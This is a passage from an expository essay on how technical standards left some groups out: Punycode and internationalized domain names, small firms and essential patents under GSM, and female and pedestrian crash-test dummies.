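The DNS itself stores each character of a name in an eight-bit byte, which leaves room for 128 values beyond ASCII. But name servers treated capital and small letters as equivalent only for A to Z, and some refused names that broke the host-name rule, as did many applications. Mail software expected seven-bit text.

The extra values also had no agreed meaning. Byte 252 stood for ü on a Western European computer and for the Cyrillic letter ь on a Russian Windows machine, so "bücher" sent as raw bytes from one to the other could appear as "bьcher". Unicode, which gives each character its own number regardless of script, removed that ambiguity in the 1990s, but only for programs that used it.

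Karp (2005), in *Internationalized Domain Names in the Management of Cultural Heritage*, described a deadlock in which developers would support these names only if they expected people to use them, and people would use them only once the software worked. Arthur's model has the same feedback, since each new user benefits the next, in this case by giving developers more reason to make the software work.

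### Early Asian systems

Several organisations in Asia introduced their own systems without a standard. In 1998 researchers at the National University of Singapore built a system that translated names in Chinese and other scripts into ASCII before they reached ordinary name servers, and the company i-DNS.net commercialised it. From 2000 China's registry, CNNIC, offered names ending in .中国 ("China"), which worked only for people who had installed CNNIC's software or whose internet provider had adapted its servers. Firms such as 3721 in China and Netpia in South Korea sold keywords, which a browser add-on looked up in the firm's private list. In November 2000 the American company VeriSign, which ran .com, began accepting Chinese, Japanese and Korean names in another encoding. Names bought under one system often did not work for users of another.

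The IETF set up a working group in early 2000 with James Seng of i-DNS.net as one of its two chairs, so people who needed non-Latin names had a leading role in writing the standard. Some participants wanted to send names directly in UTF-8, an eight-bit form of Unicode, which would have meant upgrading software across the internet. The group instead left the DNS unchanged and had the user's own program convert each name to ASCII. It published the standard in March 2003.

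### How bücher becomes xn--bcher-kva

The program first puts the name into a standard form, so that "Bücher" and "bücher" give the same result. It then applies Punycode, an encoding by Adam Costello of the University of California, Berkeley:

1. Copy the ASCII letters in order and add a hyphen, which gives `bcher-`.
2. Find the missing letter's number. Unicode numbers ü as 252, and Punycode starts counting at 128, the first number after ASCII, so ü is 124 steps along.
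3. Find its place. Five letters leave six gaps, numbered from 0 (before the b) to 5 (after the r), and ü belongs in gap 1.
4. Combine the two as 124 × 6 + 1 = 745.
5. Write 745 in letters and digits, where a to z stand for 0 to 25 and the digits 0 to 9 for 26 to 35. The first character counts ones and the second counts thirty-fives. Since 745 = 10 + 21 × 35, the characters are k (10) and v (21), and a final a (0) marks the end of the number.
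6. Put `xn--` in front, to show that the name is encoded.

To reverse the process, a program divides 745 by 6. The quotient, 124, identifies the letter as ü, and the remainder, 1, puts it after the b. Names with no ASCII letters work the same way. ICANN's *Universal Acceptance Readiness Evaluations* gives the Hindi example परीका, which becomes `xn--11b5bs1di`. Name servers receive only letters, digits and hyphens, so they need no upgrade.

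The retrofit initially left the last part of the name, the top-level domain, in Latin letters. Someone typing a Cyrillic name under .com had to switch keyboards to finish it, and in Arabic the direction of writing changed too. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates top-level domains, approved the first country codes in other scripts in 2010. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates received Arabic ones that May, and Russia received .рф. More than half of web pages already used Unicode by that year, according to Citizen Ex, a web project by James Bridle, so addresses lagged well behind web pages in supporting other scripts. As of June 2025, there were 151 top-level domains in other scripts, 61 of them for countries, according to cctld.ru's *ICANN releases annual Internationalized Domain Names report*.

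### Look-alike names

Many letters in different scripts look the same. In 2005 a group of security researchers registered "paypal.com" with a Cyrillic а in place of the first Latin a. People could not see the difference, but Punycode encoded the name as `xn--pypal-4ve`, which led to a different site. Browser makers responded by showing the encoded form of suspicious names, which also harmed owners of legitimate ones. UASG, a volunteer group that worked with ICANN from 2015 to 2025, reports in *Celebrating 10 Years of the Universal Acceptance Steering Group* (2025) that browsers and social media platforms used to display a legitimate Lao name as a long string beginning with `xn--`. UASG also reports that all major browsers now show names in their original script.

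*Review and Recommendations for Internationalized Domain Names (IDNs)* (Klensin, Faltstrom and Karp, 2006) described problems in registering and using such names, and recommended that the IETF revise its standards. Bortzmeyer (2006), in *RFC 4690*, thought the review rather negative. He noted that internationalized names had always met fierce opposition, partly from people who regretted that not everyone wrote in English. The IETF completed its revision in 2010.

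### E-mail addresses and sign-up forms

Punycode could not solve the problem for e-mail. It can encode the part of an address after the @ sign, but only the receiving mail server may interpret the part before it. Levine notes in an article for UASG that until 2010, e-mail addresses used only unaccented Latin letters and digits, even for people who wrote in Russian or Hindi. The IETF's solution sends the address in UTF-8, so every mail server that handles the message must support UTF-8 addresses.

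Websites add another obstacle when their sign-up forms check an address before accepting it. UASG has tested this with sample addresses on about a thousand sites since 2017:

| Test address | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New short ending in Latin letters | 91% | 97% |
| New longer ending in Latin letters | 78% | 90% |
| Entirely in a local script | 8% | 14% |

Some of these rejections have nothing to do with script. In 2017 more than a fifth of sites rejected addresses with longer endings in plain Latin letters, probably because programmers had assumed that every ending was two or three letters long. But script accounts for most of the gap. In the 2019 test, described in cctld.ru's *HTML5 not compliant with Universal Acceptance of internationalized emails*, half the sites accepted an address with a Latin mailbox and a Chinese name before .org. Punycode would have converted that address to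 plain ASCII, but the sites that rejected it did not use this existing solution. The 2019 UASG report also called HTML5 a "roadblock" because its built-in check for e-mail fields allowed only ASCII before the @. Acceptance of fully local addresses rose by six percentage points in eight years. At that pace, it would take more than a century to match acceptance of the short Latin endings.

Mail servers have adapted faster. CircleID's *ICANN Sets Guidelines to Advance Universal Acceptance of Internationalized Domains and Email* (2026) reports that 29.2 per cent of domains had servers that could handle local-script email addresses in 2026, up from 19.5 per cent in 2021. This figure probably overstates ordinary users' access to such addresses, because it counts servers that accept mail from them even if they do not offer them to their own customers. Gmail and Outlook both accept mail from these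 addresses, and a change by one large provider affects every domain it serves. ICANN's survey also covers only generic endings such as .com, which leaves out .cn, .ru and .in, and the number of servers it tests has fallen.

In September 2026 ICANN published guidelines that ask developers to fix programming libraries, sign-in systems and spam filters together, because one component without support can block the rest. CircleID points out that some of the tests behind this work are old, with the browser tests dating from 2022 and the sign-in service tests from 2023.

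Demand for these names seems low. EURid's *IDN Market Report 2026 Highlights Ongoing Challenges for Multilingual Internet Adoption* (2026) finds that registrations are still falling and that ten top-level domains hold about 76 per cent of them. EURid, which runs .eu, concludes that technical readiness is no longer the main obstacle and that many users choose Latin names out of habit or because they doubt the alternatives will work. That doubt is reasonable where six sites in seven reject an address, so low demand doesn't show what people would choose if the names worked everywhere.

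### Limited equipment or missing people

Critics call this history "ASCII imperialism." James (2015), on a mailing list for historians of computing, recommended Pargman and Palme's chapter of that name and mentioned that the phrase may come from the Finnish library activist Mikael Böök, who is hard to search for because his surname is spelled with "ö". On the critics' reading, Americans built ASCII around English because nobody else was there to object. The rival explanation is that early equipment could not have handled a larger code.

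Cost and technical limits mostly explain why ASCII had so few characters. Hymel points out in *ASCII* that seven bits cost less to transmit than eight. An eighth bit would have lengthened every message by a seventh. According to Wikipedia, the committee also considered a code with shift characters, which would have fitted more symbols into fewer bits, but one transmission error could have made a long stretch of text unreadable. Even eight bits allow only 256 characters, far too few for Chinese. The committee included an escape character for switching to other character sets, and Japan used this method with its 1978 standard of more than 6,000 characters. Europeans were present for much of the work and changed some details, so the absence of other countries explains little about the size of the code.

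Limited memory is a much weaker explanation for the host-name rule. The 24-character limit is the part most likely to have saved space, and the IETF raised it in 1989 without changing which characters were allowed. The DNS already used eight bits for each character, and German terminals needed only seven to display ü. German delegates had helped to shape the international version of ASCII in 1962, but that gave them no say over a file format written at SRI. Names under .de could not contain ü until 2004.

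Another practical reason for a small alphabet was that an operator anywhere on the network had to be able to type any host name. In 1985 an American terminal could not enter Chinese, and Unicode did not yet exist. A Chinese or Japanese engineer at SRI would therefore have had no shared character set to propose.

A smaller request might have succeeded in 1989. The IETF was already telling programmers to accept names that were longer or began with a digit, and it could have added a sentence telling them to pass on characters they did not recognise instead of rejecting them. This would have taken little effort and might have made UTF-8 names a realistic option in 2000. Many programmers would probably have ignored the advice, as those who write sign-up forms still do, decades after their computers began supporting Unicode.

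## Small firms and the GSM mobile phone standard

GSM is the digital mobile phone system that European countries launched in the early 1990s. Several companies held patents on methods that every GSM phone had to use, whereas anyone may use ASCII or HTML without paying. A handful of large manufacturers came to dominate the market. Critics say that small firms had little part in writing the standard and then had to pay their rivals for permission to follow it.

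### How Europe wrote GSM

In the early 1980s European countries ran incompatible mobile networks, so a car phone bought in Sweden did not work in West Germany. In 1982 CEPT, an association of Europe's postal and telephone administrations, set up a committee, Groupe Spécial Mobile, to design a shared system. Most of the committee's members worked for the state monopolies that ran the telephone networks. Manufacturers built prototypes for the committee but had no seats of their own in CEPT.

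The committee tested rival radio systems in Paris in 1986 and early in 1987 settled on a basic method in which eight callers would share each radio channel by transmitting in separate short time slots. That September, operators from 13 countries agreed to build GSM networks. The European Community also reserved radio frequencies for the system, which kept competing standards out of those bands.

In 1988 work on GSM began to move to ETSI, a new standards body that manufacturers could join. Under the founding rules it adopted in March (ETSI, 1988), manufacturers could send experts to its technical committees at their own expense. Members had to be established in the CEPT area, but foreign companies could take part through European subsidiaries, as the American firm Motorola did. ETSI could also invite outsiders as observers, who could speak but not vote.

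Countries voted on standards. France, West Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had ten votes each, Finland had three and Monaco had one, out of a total of 107. A standard needed 71 per cent of the votes cast. Each national delegation was supposed to consider the views of its operators, manufacturers and users, so a small Finnish manufacturer could only try to influence how Finland cast its three votes.

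### How turnover affects votes today

ETSI now lets companies vote directly on many matters, and their weight depends on their telecoms turnover. In 1988 turnover had affected only their fees. These are some of the weights in the rules that ETSI (2026) brought into force in September:

| Member | Votes |
|---|---|
| Small or medium-sized firm, university or non-profit user association | 3 |
| Larger company, turnover up to €135 million | 4 |
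| Turnover of €451–700 million | 8 |
| Turnover of €2,001–3,500 million | 16 |
| Turnover above €8 billion | 29 |

A proposal still needs 71 per cent of the votes cast. If 23 small firms support a proposal and one of the biggest companies opposes it, it fails with 69 votes out of 98, though the support of one more small firm would pass it. Three of the biggest companies together can defeat 70 small firms. The scale still gives small members more votes than their turnover would justify, since a company with €8.1 billion has sixty times the turnover of one with €135 million but only about seven times the votes.

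These weights cannot explain what happened to small firms in GSM, because countries cast the votes when ETSI took over the work. Countries still decide on formal European Standards, and ETSI's committees try to reach consensus before voting. In 3GPP, the global partnership that now writes mobile standards, each member has one vote whatever its size, although a large company can join through several subsidiaries.

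### Patents that nobody could avoid

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, usually twenty years. Competitors can often design around a patent, but not around a standard-essential patent, which covers an invention that is part of a standard. For example, a phone that encodes speech differently from the standard will not work on the network.

Two companies that both own essential patents can sign a cross-licence, which lets each use the other's inventions, often for little or no money. A company without patents has nothing to exchange, so it has to pay for a licence.

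GSM's designers knew about this danger while they were still developing the standard. *The History of the ETSI IPR Policy*, by Pocknell and Djavaherian, quotes a 1987 report to the GSM committee, which warned that a standard could hand one supplier a "windfall" monopoly. An April 1988 report on patents, written two years before the first version of GSM was complete, warned of a serious risk of "distortion of market forces against SMEs" (small and medium-sized firms) unless every manufacturer made the same promise to license its patents.

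### Motorola's refusal

The network operators tried to solve the problem with their buying power. In 1988 they drafted a contract under which every supplier would license its essential patents free to the others building GSM equipment. Manufacturers protested, and Motorola refused to sign. The operators then asked only for licences on fair and reasonable terms, but Motorola offered licences only in exchange for other companies' essential patents, not for cash.

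Motorola could insist on this because it had patented its inventions far more heavily than its European competitors. Those competitors had sold mainly to national telephone monopolies, which gave them little reason to use patents against one another. The operators also needed Motorola's equipment to open their networks on time.

On 5 April 1993, Motorola announced that it and Nokia would license all their present and future essential GSM patents to each other (Motorola, 1993). An executive said that Motorola now had such agreements with "all the leading manufacturers of GSM equipment". Motorola presented the deals as proof of openness, because an operator could now connect one company's base stations to another's switches. This benefited operators but did not help manufacturers outside the deals.

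### Who held the patents and who sold the phones

In *Intellectual property rights, strategic technology agreements and market structure*, Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen (2002) studied how patents and alliances shaped the GSM industry. They compiled a database of essential patents from international patent statistics and manufacturers' declarations to ETSI. They compared the database with records of technology alliances, such as joint ventures and shared research projects, and with companies' market shares.

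Motorola held the largest share of essential patents, about one in five, followed by Nokia, Alcatel and Philips. Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens, Motorola and Alcatel formed the core of the alliance network, and by 1996 they had about 85 per cent of the market. The study concluded that Motorola's strong patent position let it dictate who could enter in the market's early years.

The evidence for Motorola's power over entry to the market is good, but patents do not fully explain how the firms ranked in sales. Philips held more essential patents than Ericsson or Siemens but sold much less GSM equipment than either. Ericsson and Siemens had long supplied telephone exchanges to the companies that were now buying GSM networks. Companies also prefer strong partners, so a central place in the alliance network may be a result of success as well as a cause.

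### What a firm without patents paid

Bekkers and West (2006), in *The effect of strategic patenting on cumulative innovation in UMTS standardization*, put total GSM royalties at 0 to 13 per cent. The leading manufacturers paid rates at or near the bottom of that range because they had cross-licences. If the rate applied to the wholesale price, a newcomer paying the top rate would have paid €26 on a €200 phone. A cross-licensed competitor could keep that money as profit or use it to cut its price.

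Such totals may overstate what newcomers paid, because they usually add up the rates that patent owners ask for before any bargaining. Bekkers and West also thought that some manufacturers of the next generation of phones might be shipping products without taking every licence. A small firm that did this saved money but risked a lawsuit once it became worth suing.

### Three groups outside the deals

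Small European manufacturers, Japanese manufacturers and later entrants all came off badly in the early GSM market, but for different reasons:

| Group | Place in the GSM committees | Essential patents to trade | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small European makers | Could join ETSI and send experts | Few or none | Many sold up or left |
| Japanese makers | Observers at most, unless they had a European subsidiary | Few at first | Entered late and stayed small in Europe |
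| Later entrants, such as Samsung | Not yet in the European market | None at first | Entered by buying licences |

Small European firms could take part in ETSI, but paying an engineer to attend meetings for years cost them proportionately more than it cost Siemens. Two Danish firms, Dancall and Cetelco, had the skills to make GSM phones. They formed a joint company in 1988 to share the development costs and had a working phone by 1992. But the project strained both firms financially, and foreign companies took them over. Neither firm is among the patent holders that Bekkers and West list.

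The Japanese manufacturers are the clearest example of a missing group, since ETSI's membership rule kept out companies based outside Europe. Motorola's experience suggests that this barrier was not absolute, because it was also a foreign company but had European subsidiaries and patents that its competitors needed.

Later entrants could not have attended the standard-setting meetings because they were not yet making GSM phones. As in Arthur's model, other people's earlier choices had closed off their alternatives. But the barrier they faced was financial, and some overcame it. Bekkers and West note that the Korean companies LG and Samsung gained a foothold in the world phone market by licensing technology from Qualcomm. By 2005 Samsung had declared 86 essential patents of its own for the next generation of phones.

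### Qualcomm

Irwin Jacobs and six colleagues founded Qualcomm in San Diego in 1985. The company proposed a mobile system based on code-division multiple access (CDMA), in which many callers share one wide channel at the same time. Each call has its own code, which the receiver uses to separate that call from the others.

When Qualcomm demonstrated its system to operators in November 1989, the American industry's committee had already chosen a method based on time slots, like GSM's. Qualcomm went to individual operators instead and persuaded some of them to pay for trials. In 1993 the American industry adopted Qualcomm's system as a second standard, and South Korea chose it for its national network.

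So a small latecomer could get its technology standardised after a committee had picked a rival. American regulators helped by letting operators choose their own technology. In Europe, the frequencies were reserved for GSM, so Qualcomm would have had nowhere to run a competing network, however many operators it convinced. Qualcomm was also an exceptional firm, and people remember it because it succeeded.

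Qualcomm's patents then gave it power over a standard it did little to write. In the late 1990s ETSI and its partners chose a version of CDMA for UMTS, the European third-generation (3G) system. Bekkers and West found that Qualcomm made no proposals to ETSI, because it was promoting a competing system, and was relatively absent while others drafted the standard. Yet it had declared 228 essential patents, and it had applied for almost nine in ten of them by 1996, before that choice. Later patents cited Qualcomm's patents more than twice as often as the average for the whole set, a rough sign of their value.

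### ETSI's licensing policy

Between 1990 and 1994 ETSI tried to write rules that would prevent another dispute like the one with Motorola. According to Pocknell and Djavaherian, an early draft required members to promise to license any future patent that turned out to be essential. Opponents feared that a competitor could force a company to license its most valuable invention by getting it written into a standard. An American trade association for computer makers complained to the European Commission, which asked ETSI whether compulsory licensing in advance might break competition law. ETSI dropped the draft.

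The policy it adopted in November 1994 is still in force with small changes. It works in four steps:

1. A member that knows it may own an essential patent makes reasonable efforts to tell ETSI in good time, but does not have to search its files.
2. ETSI's director-general asks the owner to promise, within three months, to license the patent on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise is irrevocable.
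3. The owner may demand that anyone who takes a licence offers its own essential patents in return.
4. If the owner refuses before the standard is published, ETSI looks for another technology that would do the job.

A firm that can offer only money can get a licence under a FRAND promise, which it could not do under Motorola's offer in the early 1990s. But the FRAND policy came too late for the first GSM phones, which went on sale in 1992, and it does not define a fair price or how to calculate one.

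The policy's critics disagree about what it requires. Pocknell and Djavaherian, two patent-licensing lawyers, argue from the record of the early 1990s that its drafters meant licences to be available to every company that asked. They say the ban on discrimination was largely meant to protect small and medium-sized firms. Patent owners say the wording is loose and leaves them free to negotiate. Some refuse to license component makers and deal only with companies that sell the finished product, where the price, and so the royalty, is higher.

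The 1988 warning supports Pocknell and Djavaherian on the purpose of the rules, although they argue for the companies that pay royalties, and Pocknell owns a consultancy whose founders helped develop the policy. Their case is weaker on the details, because ETSI dropped a stricter text after large patent owners objected. The vague wording was probably needed to reach agreement.

Vagueness hurts small firms more than large ones, because going to court may be the only way to find out what is fair. Pocknell and Djavaherian cite an estimate that ETSI's policy accounts for about three-quarters of all litigation over standard-essential patents. They also cite a 2021 court filing in which a trade group said that some small makers of connected devices had dropped planned products for fear of later disputes over ETSI's standards.

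### From 3G to 5G

Bekkers and West worked through a 2,427-page ETSI report to count the patents for 3G. The report contained 6,313 notices about the system, but many covered the same invention in different countries, and removing duplicates left 1,227. They compared 3G with GSM at the same age, six years after the first stable version of each standard:

| | GSM | 3G (UMTS) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies declaring essential patents | 23 | 73 |
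| Essential patents declared | 140 | 1,227 |
| Estimated total royalty | 0–13% | 20% |
| Who led the work | Network operators | Manufacturers |

The number of owners tripled, but Nokia, Ericsson, Qualcomm and InterDigital declared 888 of the patents, or 72 per cent, and the top twelve companies declared 97 per cent. InterDigital was small for the industry, with annual telecoms revenue below €135 million, and made its money mainly from licences.

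Companies decide for themselves which patents to declare essential, and many declare too many. Another study, cited by Bekkers and West, judged only 21 per cent of a sample of 3G patents to be essential. The 20 per cent royalty is one consultancy's estimate. In 2002 Nokia proposed capping total royalties at 5 per cent but won little support. A patent pool, which sells one licence covering several owners' patents, attracted only seven of the 73 companies. A manufacturer with no patents could therefore face dozens of separate negotiations.

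Taking part in the drafting helped some companies build up patents. Nokia's and Ericsson's applications for 3G patents peaked in 1998 and 1999, when their engineers were promoting their joint design and writing the details in ETSI's committees. An engineer in those meetings knew which problems the standard would have to solve and could patent a solution before it went into the text. A firm that could not afford to attend would have found this much harder.

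The pattern continued in 3GPP, which took over 3G and went on to write the 4G and 5G standards. Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, Ericsson, Nokia and LG are among the largest owners of declared 5G patents, so Asian companies have joined the leaders, but the leaders are still large firms. *Membership, governance, and lobbying in standard-setting organizations* (Fiedler, Larrain and Prüfer, 2023) cites a 2017 study of 3GPP that found a few very active companies and many smaller ones that attended meetings but contributed very little to the text. Counting members would therefore give a misleading picture of who writes the standard.

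These firms may have good reasons to attend without contributing. In a mathematical model by Fiedler and colleagues, companies join a standards body either to get their own technology adopted or to learn from the others. When the cost of getting a technology adopted is moderate, the largest inventors join to promote their technology and the smallest join to learn. Medium-sized firms stay away because they are unlikely to win a place in the standard and already know much of what they would hear. At higher costs, only the largest join.

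Data from 3GPP give some support to the claim about learning. Earlier research summarised by Fiedler and colleagues found that participating firms had higher revenues, including firms with no essential patents. Firms that did little research gained most from meetings attended by firms that did a lot.

In their model, royalties also fall when companies that only use a standard get more say over it. These users gain more than the patent owners lose, until inventors no longer find it worth contributing and the standard gets worse. The research received funding from Qualcomm, which earns royalties and would lose from a large shift of power to users. The researchers state that the funding did not affect their results. The model supports giving users more power up to a point, but it cannot show how close 3GPP is to that point.

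### Patents, scale or absence

Patents best explain who could enter the GSM market at the start. Motorola and Qualcomm were outsiders in Europe, but they did well because other companies needed their inventions, whether or not they had helped write the standard. Small European makers could attend the meetings, but this gave them little protection without patents.

Scale better explains which companies stayed in the market. Developing a GSM phone cost about the same whether a company sold fifty thousand or five million of them. That cost would have strained Dancall and Cetelco even if every licence had been free. Scale also explains some of the difference in patents, since a large company can pay for more research, patent lawyers and engineers on committees.

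Absence from the committees may have mattered most for the Japanese makers, but later events suggest it was not decisive even for them. Japanese companies took a leading part in designing 3G, which grew partly out of work by the national operator NTT, but Japanese phone makers still did not win a large share of the European market. Several stopped selling phones abroad in the 2000s.

Small firms might have gained something if GSM's designers had checked for patents before fixing each part of the system, as the 1987 report advised. The committee could then have chosen a free method where it worked nearly as well as a patented one. A seat on the committee would have been much less likely to win small firms free licences. When the network operators asked for free licences in 1988, Motorola refused, even though the operators had founded the committee and were going to buy the equipment.

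## Women and pedestrians in crash-test rules

Crash-test rules set how well a car must protect people in a collision. Governments make them compulsory, so patents matter far less here than they did in GSM. Women and pedestrians need the tests to include bodies like theirs. Critics say that for decades the tests mainly measured how well a car protected an average-sized man sitting inside it. Women can choose a safer car if someone publishes the figures, but pedestrians don't have that option because other people buy the cars that hit them.

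### What a crash-test rule fixes

A crash-test dummy is a steel and plastic body with sensors that record forces, accelerations and the compression of the chest. The authors of a rule have to choose the dummy, the position of its seat, the type and speed of the impact, and the highest readings a car may produce. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, makes these choices. In one test under FMVSS 208, its rule on frontal crashes, a car hits a rigid wall at up to 35 miles (56 km) an hour with belted dummies in the front seats. The limits depend on the dummy:

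| | Mid-sized male | Small female |
|---|---|---|
| Height and weight | 5 ft 9 in, 171 lb | 4 ft 11 in, 108 lb |
| Seat position | Middle of its track | Fully forward |
| Head injury score | 700 | 700 |
| Chest compression | 63 mm | 52 mm |
| Force on each thigh | 10.0 kN | 6.8 kN |

The head score (HIC) combines how sharply the head slows down with how long this lasts. If the deceleration is steady, HIC equals the deceleration in g (multiples of gravity) raised to the power of 2.5, times the duration in seconds. A head that slows at 74 g for 15 thousandths of a second scores about 700, and one that slows at 85 g for the same time scores about 1,000.

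Engineers tune seat belts and air bags to meet crash-test limits. If the tests use only a larger dummy, a car can pass even though its belt would press too hard on a smaller person's chest.

### A mid-sized man and a scaled-down woman

NHTSA first wrote a dummy into its regulations in the 1970s. According to its 2026 report to Congress, *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research*, early work centred on a mid-sized man, and engineers then scaled that design to represent a small woman and a large man. In the same decade, General Motors developed the Hybrid III, which is still the usual dummy in frontal tests. Starting with a mid-sized man made some sense at the time, since one dummy was cheaper than several and most of the people dying in cars were men.

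Scaling assumes that a small woman is a man shrunk in proportion. The small female dummy is 59 inches tall and the male 69, a ratio of 0.855. Shrinking every dimension by that ratio multiplies weight by 0.855³, or 0.625, and so reduces the male dummy's 171 pounds to 107, almost exactly the female dummy's weight. A thigh bone would keep 0.855², or 73 per cent, of its cross-section, close to the 68 per cent in the force limits above. But women's bodies differ from men's in shape as well as size. In CarDealershipGuy News' *Transportation Department debuts more accurate female crash test dummy* (2025), the head of Humanetics, the leading dummy maker, says that a woman's pelvis is more rounded and holds the seat belt differently.

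In the United States, NHTSA added a small female dummy to FMVSS 208 in 2000 because air bags had killed children and short women in otherwise survivable crashes during the 1990s. Early bags inflated with great force because they had to stop an unbelted mid-sized man. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025) describes the dummy's use in frontal crashes and in tests that set off an air bag in a stationary car. Some American side-impact tests now also use a small female dummy.

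Europe changed its rules later. Its main frontal test, from the 1990s, uses mid-sized male dummies in both front seats. A second frontal test, compulsory for new models in the EU since 2022, puts a small female dummy in the passenger seat but keeps a male dummy in the driver's seat.

Only about one woman in twenty is as small as the female dummy, and neither set of rules requires a female dummy of average size. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) tested average-sized dummies of both sexes in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4, with a rear impact at 16 km/h. In real crashes, both seats had protected women's and men's necks to significantly different degrees. The study covered only two seats, but the two dummies responded noticeably differently, and Svensson concluded that results for one sex are a poor guide to results for the other.

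### How much greater the risk is for women

The best-known estimate comes from Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall's *Vulnerability of Female Drivers Involved in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2011), which compared belted drivers in American crashes from 1998 to 2008 that federal investigators had examined in detail. After adjustment for factors such as crash severity and the driver's age and build, women's odds of severe injury were 47 per cent higher than men's.

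NHTSA's 2013 and 2022 estimates concern deaths and use a different method, which compares two people in the same car. Suppose that 100 drivers die for every 100 passengers in fatal crashes with a man in each front seat, but 117 drivers die for every 100 passengers when a woman drives and a man sits beside her. The women's extra risk is then 17 per cent. The male passengers serve as a control because they were in the same crashes as the drivers. The method therefore needs no estimate of crash speed, and differences between the cars that men and women drive cannot produce the gap.

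The 17 per cent figure was NHTSA's 2013 estimate, which drew on cars going back to the 1960s, many without air bags. According to NHTSA's summary of the 2022 study, women's extra risk of death was 18.3 per cent in models from 1960 to 2009 and 6.3 per cent in models from 2010 to 2020. That fall of about two-thirds came after American frontal tests began using a small female dummy, but also after the spread of seat belts that yield slightly under load and air bags that can inflate with less force. The dummy's own contribution is therefore uncertain, though it probably affected how carmakers tuned those devices.

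The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied how much of the injury gap between women and men comes from differences in their crashes. Brumbelow and Jermakian's *Injury Risks and Crashworthiness Benefits for Females and Males* (2021) covered crashes from 1998 to 2015 in which a car had to be towed. In frontal crashes, women were three times as likely as men to suffer a moderate injury, such as a broken bone, and twice as likely to suffer a serious one. But more than a fifth of the men had crashed in pickups, compared with fewer than one in twenty women, and men were more often driving the vehicle that struck the other.

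The researchers then limited the comparison to single-vehicle crashes and collisions between vehicles of similar size. Women were still about twice as likely as men to have a moderate injury, mostly because of leg injuries, but only slightly more likely to have a serious one. Much of the gap in serious injuries therefore came from the vehicles women drove and the types of crashes they had, which a better dummy would not change.

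A newer NHTSA injury study, which adjusted for crash type, seat belts and seating position, had similar results. Women had significantly higher odds of most moderate injuries in frontal crashes, especially to the legs. Most differences in serious injuries, and most differences in side and rear crashes, were not statistically significant. The remaining disadvantage for women in new cars is smaller than the 47 per cent that campaigners often quote, and it is largest in the lower leg, where a more realistic dummy could help.

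### THOR-05F

NHTSA's replacement for the small female Hybrid III dummy is the THOR-05F, whose shape and responses come partly from tests on women's bodies. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that NHTSA and Humanetics built three prototypes between 2015 and 2018. Researchers struck the dummies and donated human bodies in the same way and scored how closely their responses matched. A lower score means a closer match, and the target is below 2.

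| Body region | Small female Hybrid III | THOR-05F |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.77 | 1.05 |
| Neck | 2.08 | 1.11 |
| Chest | 4.25 | 1.50 |
| Abdomen | 3.36 | 1.69 |
| Legs | 2.35 | 1.22 |
| Average, including shoulder | 2.66 | 1.21 |

The old dummy's chest, which the seat belt loads most heavily, was a poor imitation of a woman's. But the first THOR-05F was too fragile. Its ribs bent and its sensors broke in a rear-seat test, so engineers redesigned the chest between 2022 and 2024. They then ran 570 tests with three dummies in four laboratories to check that each dummy gave nearly the same reading every time. Some of the old bias remains, because the researchers had results from six small female bodies for the upper chest, but for the lower chest they still scaled down data for mid-sized men.

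In November 2025 NHTSA released the design of the THOR-05F, a female crash-test dummy. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* quotes the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as acknowledging that the work "took far longer than anyone would like". Despite that headline, carmakers may buy the dummy but do not have to use it. The U.S. Department of Transportation says that a final rule must come first, and NBC News did not expect the dummy in new-car safety tests until 2027 or 2028. As of early 2026, researchers were still working out the injury limits that a rule would need to define a passing result. The THOR-05F also represents a woman of the same small size as its predecessor, so the tests would still lack a dummy representing an average-sized woman.

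A United Nations working group on "equitable occupant protection" is studying the wider problem, including the use of computer models of many different human bodies. The group's final report is due in December 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules.

### Testing a car's bonnet and bumper

Most pedestrians struck by a car are crossing in front of it. The bumper hits the leg near the knee, the front edge of the bonnet (the hood, in American usage) hits the thigh or pelvis, and the upper body swings down until the head strikes the car. Global Technical Regulation No. 9 (GTR 9), which the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted in 2008, reproduces parts of this sequence for a car travelling at 40 km/h:

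1. A technician holds one end of a wire on the ground below the front of the bumper and wraps the wire up over the bonnet. The length of wire to any point shows roughly how tall a person would have to be to hit their head there.
2. A machine fires a 3.5 kg ball, standing for a six-year-old's head, at points between 1,000 and 1,700 mm along the wire. Beyond 1,700 mm it fires a 4.5 kg ball that stands for an adult's.
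3. An area equal to at least two-thirds of the bonnet must keep HIC to 1,000 or less. The rest of the test zone may reach 1,700, because engineers cannot easily soften the bonnet above hinges and other hard parts.
4. A separate test fires an artificial leg at the bumper and limits how far its knee bends. Vehicles with high bumpers can undergo a thigh test instead.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024) puts the risk of a severe brain injury at 11 per cent at the lower head limit, a HIC of 1,000, and 36 per cent at the higher limit of 1,700. Carmakers can meet the limits by leaving more space between the bonnet and the engine, or by fitting a bonnet that pops up when a sensor detects a pedestrian.

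GTR 9, the UN regulation on pedestrian safety, also bases its adult headform on a mid-sized man's head, although its test zones are meant to cover people of many heights. On a tall pickup, a small child's head may strike the grille, below the zone that the head test covers.

Europe and Japan had similar rules before 2008. The European Commission at first accepted a voluntary commitment from carmakers, but the European Parliament pressed for a law, and a 2003 directive made tests compulsory for new models from 2005. After GTR 9, the UN turned the tests into Regulation No. 127, which participating countries adopt word for word.

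### Four decades of American proposals

The United States was early to propose a pedestrian crash rule. In January 1981, NHTSA proposed limiting how hard a bumper could hit an adult's leg at 20 miles an hour. Joan Claybrook, then at the end of her term as head of the agency, had campaigned for car safety alongside Ralph Nader and was sympathetic to pedestrians. The next administration opposed new car rules, and in 1991 NHTSA formally dropped the proposal because a softer bumper had not proved practical.

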